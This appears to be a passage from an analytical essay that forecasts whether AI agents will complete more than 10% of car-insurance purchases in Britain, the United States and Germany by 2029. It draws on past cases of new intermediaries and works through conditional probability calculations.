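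The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think this is the usual order of events. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, which make up much of a firm's work. On this view, a working agent is like the motor in the old factory, because its owner has to rearrange the work before gaining much.

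The best reply is that an AI agent, unlike a motor, can adapt to the workplace. It can read the same documents and use the same programs as an employee, and do some of the reorganising itself. New firms can also build their work around agents from the start and take customers from firms that change slowly.

AI is spreading quickly within the United States, which gives this reply some support. Earlier economically important technologies took around half a century to spread evenly across the country. From changes in Claude use over three months, Anthropic estimates that differences between states could disappear in two to five years. If the pace held, a state that used Claude at twice the average rate would be at about 1.3 times the average after one year and 1.1 times after two. But chance errors can look like convergence, because a state whose August figure happened to be too high would probably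 have a lower one in November even if its actual use hadn't changed. And equal use across states doesn't mean that the firms there have reorganised.

AI companies' own offices come closest to showing what happens when AI adoption meets little resistance. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, treats OpenAI's staff as a preview because they have training and no limits on how much AI they use. At Anthropic, agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August 2026, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). These employees produced more as they took up new AI tools. But even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so people's attention limited how much the agents could usefully do.

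Both companies sell the tools they describe, and their staff are unusually willing to change how they work. Even so, the Anthropic result fits the view of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan better than that of their critics, because an organisation that had removed most of the usual obstacles still had to redesign its work around human supervision. The result is weaker evidence against the argument about new firms, since Anthropic's agents did far more work than a company of its size could otherwise have done.

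### Using AI and buying through it

The best evidence on who uses AI agents that can act on websites comes from Perplexity's browser, Comet. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of millions of anonymous interactions with it. People in richer and better-educated countries were more likely to adopt the agent or use it actively, as were people in digital and knowledge-intensive work. This may partly reflect the price, because Perplexity first offered Comet only to subscribers paying $200 a month. Two of Perplexity's founders co-wrote the study.

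Coursework and shopping for goods were the two largest of the study's detailed categories and together made up 22% of requests. A request to compare headphones counts as shopping even if the person then buys a pair in a shop or buys nothing.

A country can therefore have many AI users while its markets work much as before. Suppose, with invented figures, that a third of adults use AI, one in ten of them lets an agent buy things, and those people use the agent for one purchase in twenty. Agents would then make 1/3 × 1/10 × 1/20 of all purchases, or one in 600. That country could still appear near the top of Microsoft's list. None of these datasets covers purchases, so none can show whether agents have taken over a market.

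## Forecasting where AI agents will take over

In February 2011 the American trade magazine PropertyCasualty360 told insurers there was "no doubt" that British-style comparison sites would "eventually take hold in the United States". It reasonably attributed the sites' success in Britain to heavy advertising and to drivers who cared mostly about price, tried unfamiliar brands and were used to buying without advice. By 2009 more than half of private car-insurance sales in Britain were online.

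Five years after the article appeared, less than 5% of Americans who switched insurers or were buying for the first time bought through comparison sites. The article listed ways for American insurers to prepare, such as making their computers return quotes to the sites in time. It noted that some big British insurers chose which of their brands to sell through the sites, but it did not address what would happen if America's biggest insurers kept all their brands away. The forecast also gave no deadline beyond "eventually", so a defender could still call it early instead of wrong.

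### How other forecasts fared

S&P made the opposite forecast for continental Europe, expecting no significant change in brokers' and agents' share of the market for two to three years, according to City AM. The evidence mostly supports this, since agents still sold most general insurance in Italy in 2017. But Kaesler and colleagues estimate that car insurance premiums sold through comparison sites grew by at least 10% a year in almost every European market between 2007 and 2016, more than doubling over the period. The sites probably took most of this business from insurers that already sold directly, so agents were hardly affected.

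S&P was vaguer about Germany. In December 2016, it thought comparison sites and direct selling could gradually weaken tied agents and brokers, according to Intelligent Insurer's *No return to soft market for German motor insurers*. Nobody can score that forecast, because "could gradually" fits almost any result.

Mobile money spread more slowly than forecasters expected. In 2009 the GSMA and CGAP, a World Bank research group on financial services for poor people, estimated that it could reach as many as 364 million people without bank accounts by 2012. In June 2012 the GSMA counted about 30 million active customers. The forecasters had started from the number of people who would have a phone but no bank account, which measures need. They allowed too little for central banks that kept phone companies out and for the years it takes to recruit cash agents. The demand did exist, since customers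 used 894 million accounts within a 90-day period in 2025.

Two forecasts for Uber were wrong in opposite directions. In June 2014 Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, valued the company at $5.9 billion, about a third of the value investors had just given it. He assumed that people spent $100 billion a year on taxis and hired cars, that this spending would grow by 6% a year, and that Uber would win a tenth of it. On those assumptions, Uber's passengers would be spending 100 × 1.06¹⁰ × 0.10, or about $18 billion a year, after ten years.

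Bill Gurley, an investor in Uber, replied that a cheap car a few minutes away would attract people who rarely took taxis. Damodaran translated this argument into a $300 billion market growing by 3% a year, with 40% for Uber, which comes to $161 billion after ten years. In 2024 passengers spent about $83 billion on Uber rides. Damodaran's own figure was less than a quarter of that, because he had measured the market by the customers of the old service. The figure based on Gurley's argument was about twice actual spending. One reason is that Uber handed its businesses in China, Russia and South-East Asia to local rivals between 2016 and 2018.

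Investors also make forecasts when they trade shares. When shares in Mony Group, which owns MoneySuperMarket, fell to a 13-year low in February 2026, many were betting that AI would take its customers. In *The market reaction to AI shopping*, the Australian consultant Ron Arnold argued that they were moving too fast because changes in how people buy insurance take years, though he expected AI agents to matter a great deal in the end. On 3 December the company forecast annual profits near the top of the expected range, and EconoTimes' *Mony Group Sees Adjusted EBITDA at Upper End of Forecast* (2026) quotes an analyst who said its car-insurance business had grown for four quarters running. Ten months of good results do not settle the argument, because a share price depends on profits many years ahead.

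### Common traps

A forecaster needs to know how often new intermediaries succeed, which studies of hand-picked cases can't establish. Eight of the 22 countries Evans and Pirchio chose, or 36%, were fast successes, but Pelletier and colleagues followed mobile-money providers in 90 countries. If Evans and Pirchio's sample included every fast success among those 90, the rate was 8 in 90, or 9%. If it missed as many as it included, the rate was 18%.

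Relying on famous cases biases a forecast in the same way as hand-picking a sample. Most people who think about ride-hailing know about New York, but few know about the cities where an app opened and closed within a year. For American car insurance, a fairer starting point is a list of every serious attempt to sell it in a new way, including Google Compare and the retailer Overstock's insurance shop.

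A forecast should also estimate the probability that the law will change. Nigeria eventually admitted phone companies to mobile money, and Hungary let Uber back in. Laws can also tighten, as South Korea's did for the ride-hailing service Tada. If a ban has a 10% chance of ending in any year, it has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of ending within three years and a 65% chance within ten.

A forecast can also be right about a product but wrong about the market. A 2015 prediction that mobile money would fail in India would have been right, but Indians started paying by phone through UPI instead. In insurance, the broker that MoneySuperMarket's owner is planning might take the place of an independent AI agent.

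How successful comparison sites appear in a market can depend on the measure used. According to City AM, S&P contrasted their two-thirds share of car policies in Britain with single-digit shares on the continent. The gap would have looked much smaller with the FCA's figure of 31% for Britain. Forrester's *Digital Influence Drives Online Non-Life Insurance Sales In Europe* uses another measure, and finds that online research influenced three-quarters of new car-insurance purchases in Britain. An insurer can use that figure to decide where to advertise, but can learn little from it about who made the sale.

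The same confusion has already begun with AI. *Test* (2026), a German article on ChatGPT as an insurance adviser, cites a finding by the technology association Bitkom that one consumer in ten had asked an AI for advice before taking out insurance. Hardly any of those people let the AI buy the policy, but a careless reader could conclude that AI already has 10% of the German market.

### Questions to ask about a market

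The explanations tested on the three cases lead to five questions that a forecaster can try to answer before an intermediary arrives.

| Question | What to measure | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| What does the existing service cost people? | money, time and failures | In 2007 the average Kenyan household lived 9.2 km from a bank branch |
| Who must agree to be listed? | market share of the suppliers that would lose by joining | Four insurers with about half the American market stayed off Google Compare |
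| What do the rules forbid, and who would defend them? | how many people live off the rule, and how well organised they are | South Korea had about 250,000 taxis and an election six weeks away |
| How often do people choose afresh? | share of customers free to change supplier each year | Italian insurers could hold customers for ten years |
| Can the service borrow users from another market? | people who already use its owner's other products for something similar | OPay's customers could pay anyone with a Nigerian bank account |

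Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to appear first in markets, such as insurance shopping, where people already hire human agents or where large websites match buyers with sellers. Brokers and matching sites tend to exist where searching is hard, so their presence is a reasonable guide to where agents are needed. But it doesn't reliably predict where agents will take over, because incumbents in these markets make money from that difficulty.

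They also expect AI agents to spread sooner where people can easily describe what they want. In car insurance, for example, a driver has to explain little more than the cover they want and how much of a claim they could afford to pay themselves. By contrast, someone buying a house may not know what they want until they see it.

The people who would defend a rule matter as much as the rule itself. In 2017, in a case brought by an association of insurance agents, a Munich appeals court ruled that Check24 had to make clear to customers that it was a broker, and had to question and advise them more thoroughly. The association would presumably watch an AI agent that sold insurance just as closely.

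How often people choose affects how quickly they can form a new habit. By the end of 2029, a British driver will have had three chances to try an AI agent at renewal, while a weekly food shopper will have had about 150. But people don't always use a chance to switch. LexisNexis Risk Solutions found that most British drivers who shop around stay with their insurer.

Offering a new service to an existing product's users solves the problem of critical mass only if those users want the service. Meta released its AI agent Muse on 8 September 2026, and it reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (2026). But most people who searched for insurance online already used Google, and Google still closed its comparison service. OpenAI's dots start with a narrower group of users in Britain, where only customers who pay for ChatGPT can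 use them, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI rolls out AI assistant dots in UK* (2026).

### A worked forecast for car insurance

The following illustrative forecast is about whether AI agents will complete more than 10% of new car-insurance purchases in Britain, the United States and Germany by the end of 2029. A 10% share is far short of taking over, but it would be easier to reach within three years. The probabilities are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and redo the calculation.

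A new purchase here means that a driver buys a policy in 2029 from an insurer they were not already with. An AI agent counts as completing the purchase if it fills in the application and places the order, even if the driver then approves the payment with a fingerprint. A chatbot that can sell only one insurer's policies does not count, because it is that insurer's sales tool rather than an intermediary.

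A purchase through a comparison site's app inside a chatbot counts only if the AI agent takes it all the way to payment, without sending the driver elsewhere to finish. In Market Realist's *Can You Actually Buy Car Insurance Through AI?* (2026), an admiring review of Insurify's ChatGPT app, the reviewer got real quotes without visiting Insurify's website. To buy, a driver then went to the insurer's own site, where the form was already filled in, or in some cases to Insurify's licensed agency. Purchases completed on the insurer's site would not count. In August 2026, the app gave full quotes in only 11 states.

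More companies are making their products available in chatbots. *Ageas claims UK motor insurer first on ChatGPT* (Simms, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the insurer Ageas had followed MoneySuperMarket and Aviva into ChatGPT, offering car insurance quotes through its Esure brand. Ageas claimed this was a first for a British motor insurer. Offering quotes in a chatbot is still a much smaller step than letting an AI agent buy.

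The 10% target is harder to reach in some countries than in others. British drivers already buy most new policies online. If half of them were using AI to shop for insurance by 2029, up from 15% in early 2026, one in five of those users would have to let it complete the purchase to meet the target. Americans bought 48% of new car policies online in JD Power's 2026 research, so AI agents would have to make more than a fifth of online sales there, unless they also attracted people who now buy by phone or in an office. In Germany, if a third of new policies sell online (an assumption), AI agents would have to make 30% of online sales.

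Three things have to be true for AI agents to pass 10%:

- They must be able to buy from insurers that together sell at least half of new policies.
- The rules on selling insurance and making payments must allow it.
- More than one new buyer in ten must be willing to let an AI agent finish the purchase.

For Britain, suppose the three chances are 70%, 80% and 38%. They aren't independent, so we can't simply multiply them to get 21%. All three depend on whether people get used to letting AI agents spend their money on ordinary things such as groceries and train tickets. If they do, more drivers will trust an agent with insurance, insurers will have more to lose by keeping agents out, and the regulator will be under more pressure to write rules for them.

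Suppose there is a 50% chance that people get used to this by 2029. The British estimate then looks like this:

| Britain | If people get used to it | If they don't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough insurers accept AI agents | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| The rules allow it | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Enough drivers are willing | 70% | 5% | 38% |
| All three | 57% | 2% | 29% |

The correct answer is 29%, not the 21% that comes from multiplying the averages in the first three rows. Multiplying the averages mixes the two possible futures, as if drivers might be eager while insurers behaved as though nobody was interested. Another way to avoid the mistake is to ask for each chance assuming the earlier conditions have already been met. Here that gives 70% for access, 83% for the rules and 50% for drivers, which multiply to 29%.

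Success can also make the rules less favourable, as it did for Tada. If human brokers and agents fought back once AI agents became popular, the chance of helpful rules might be 60% rather than 90%, and the British estimate would fall to 20%.

The same method gives lower figures for the other two countries. In each of the first three rows, the first number applies if people get used to AI agents spending their money, and the second if they do not.

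| | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough insurers accept AI agents | 90% / 50% | 70% / 30% | 80% / 40% |
| The rules allow it | 90% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 80% / 60% |
| Enough drivers are willing | 70% / 5% | 50% / 2% | 25% / 1% |
| Result of multiplying the averages | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Result allowing for the shared cause | 29% | 16% | 8% |

The American figure for access is the lowest because the largest insurers have a record of refusing intermediaries. Drivers' willingness is also lower than in Britain, since about half of new American policies still involve a person on the phone or in an office. Germany's main weakness is the third condition. iBusiness' *OpenAI nutzt vier deutsche Digitalplattformen für KI-Helfer dots* (2026) names Check24 as a launch partner for dots, so AI agents may soon reach many insurers there, though not HUK-Coburg. But most Germans buy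 car insurance through tied agents or brokers, and most policies end on 31 December, with notice due by 30 November. Dots arrived on 2 December, two days after the 2026 deadline, so German drivers will have only two more autumns to try AI agents before the one this forecast covers.

If the forecast also counted purchases that began in a chatbot and ended on an insurer's website, the probabilities would be much higher. Apps already provide that service, so the British chances might be 95%, 95% and 85% if people get used to AI agents, and 80%, 90% and 20% if they don't. The result is 46%, compared with 29% under the stricter rule. Two forecasters who expect the same events could give these different answers because they count different purchases.

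The three countries' results are also connected, because companies such as OpenAI and Meta sell the same AI agents in more than one of them. If Britain passed 10%, that would be strong evidence that people had got used to letting AI agents buy things, and the American estimate should roughly double, from 16% to 31%.

### What news should change the estimates

The most useful new evidence would be a count of purchases completed by AI agents. Consumer Intelligence already asks British customers whether they used AI to look for insurance, and it could also ask whether the AI completed the purchase. Suppose its survey found by the end of 2027 that 3% of new buyers had let an AI agent do this. If that result is three times as likely in the future where people get used to AI agents as in the other future, the chance of the first would rise from 50% to 75%, and the estimates would rise to 43% for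 Britain, 24% for the United States and 12% for Germany.

Without a count like this, nobody could tell whether the forecast was right. Insurers cannot always tell an AI agent from a person, since an AI agent may use an ordinary browser. Companies that sell AI agents have an incentive to publish the number of conversations about insurance but not the number of policies sold.

A sharp rise in British premiums should also help AI agents, because people with expensive policies used AI more in early 2026. LexisNexis Risk Solutions expects rising repair costs to push premiums up again and bring more drivers back to the market. The British estimate should fall if the FCA decides that an AI agent gives advice when it chooses a policy, and makes the agent's owner responsible for every bad choice. The companies that make general chatbots might not accept that responsibility, though comparison sites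 might.

In the United States, the news to watch for is a decision by State Farm, Geico, Progressive or Allstate to accept purchases from outside AI agents. If enough of them did so to raise the chance of access to 95% in both futures, the American estimate would rise from 16% to 22%. It would not rise further, because drivers would still have to want to buy that way. A court ruling that websites can shut out AI agents would lower the estimate to 9% if it cut the chance of access to 40% in one future and 10% in the other.

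Evidence from Germany will come in the autumn. If hardly any drivers who switch in November 2027 use an AI agent, only two switching seasons will remain for that to change. In the more favourable future, the chance that enough drivers are willing to use an agent is now put at 25%. If the November result lowered it to 8%, the German estimate would fall from 8% to 3%. A change in HUK-Coburg's attitude to comparison sites would matter less, because an AI agent could reach half the German market without that change.

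### A market with few gatekeepers

Hiring a plumber in Britain is a useful contrast. The dots' first British partners include Checkatrade, a directory of tradespeople, according to More About Advertising's *Santa’s little helper?* (2026). No plumber is big enough to hold back an AI agent by refusing its requests, and most would be glad of the work. If Checkatrade ended the partnership, the agent could email or phone plumbers directly. Anyone who works on a gas boiler must be on an official register, but whoever makes the booking doesn't have to be.

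Finding a plumber is also tedious. A customer may leave several messages, wait for someone to call back and stay at home for a visit. Customers can choose a different plumber for each job without waiting for a contract to end.

Suppose we want to forecast whether AI agents will find and book more than 10% of British plumbing jobs by the end of 2029. If people get used to letting AI agents spend money, there might be a 95% chance that agents get the access they need, a 95% chance that the rules allow it and a 70% chance that enough customers are willing. If people don't, the chances might be 90%, 95% and 15%. Weighting the two cases equally gives 38%. That is higher than for car insurance, even though plumbing has no equivalent of the websites where most British drivers already shop for insurance.

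Multiplying the averages gives 37%. This shortcut was badly wrong for car insurance, but it causes almost no error here because the access and rules conditions are close to certain to be met in either future. The forecast therefore depends on whether customers are willing to use an AI agent. Many people already have a plumber they trust or a neighbour who can recommend one, so an agent would save them very little.
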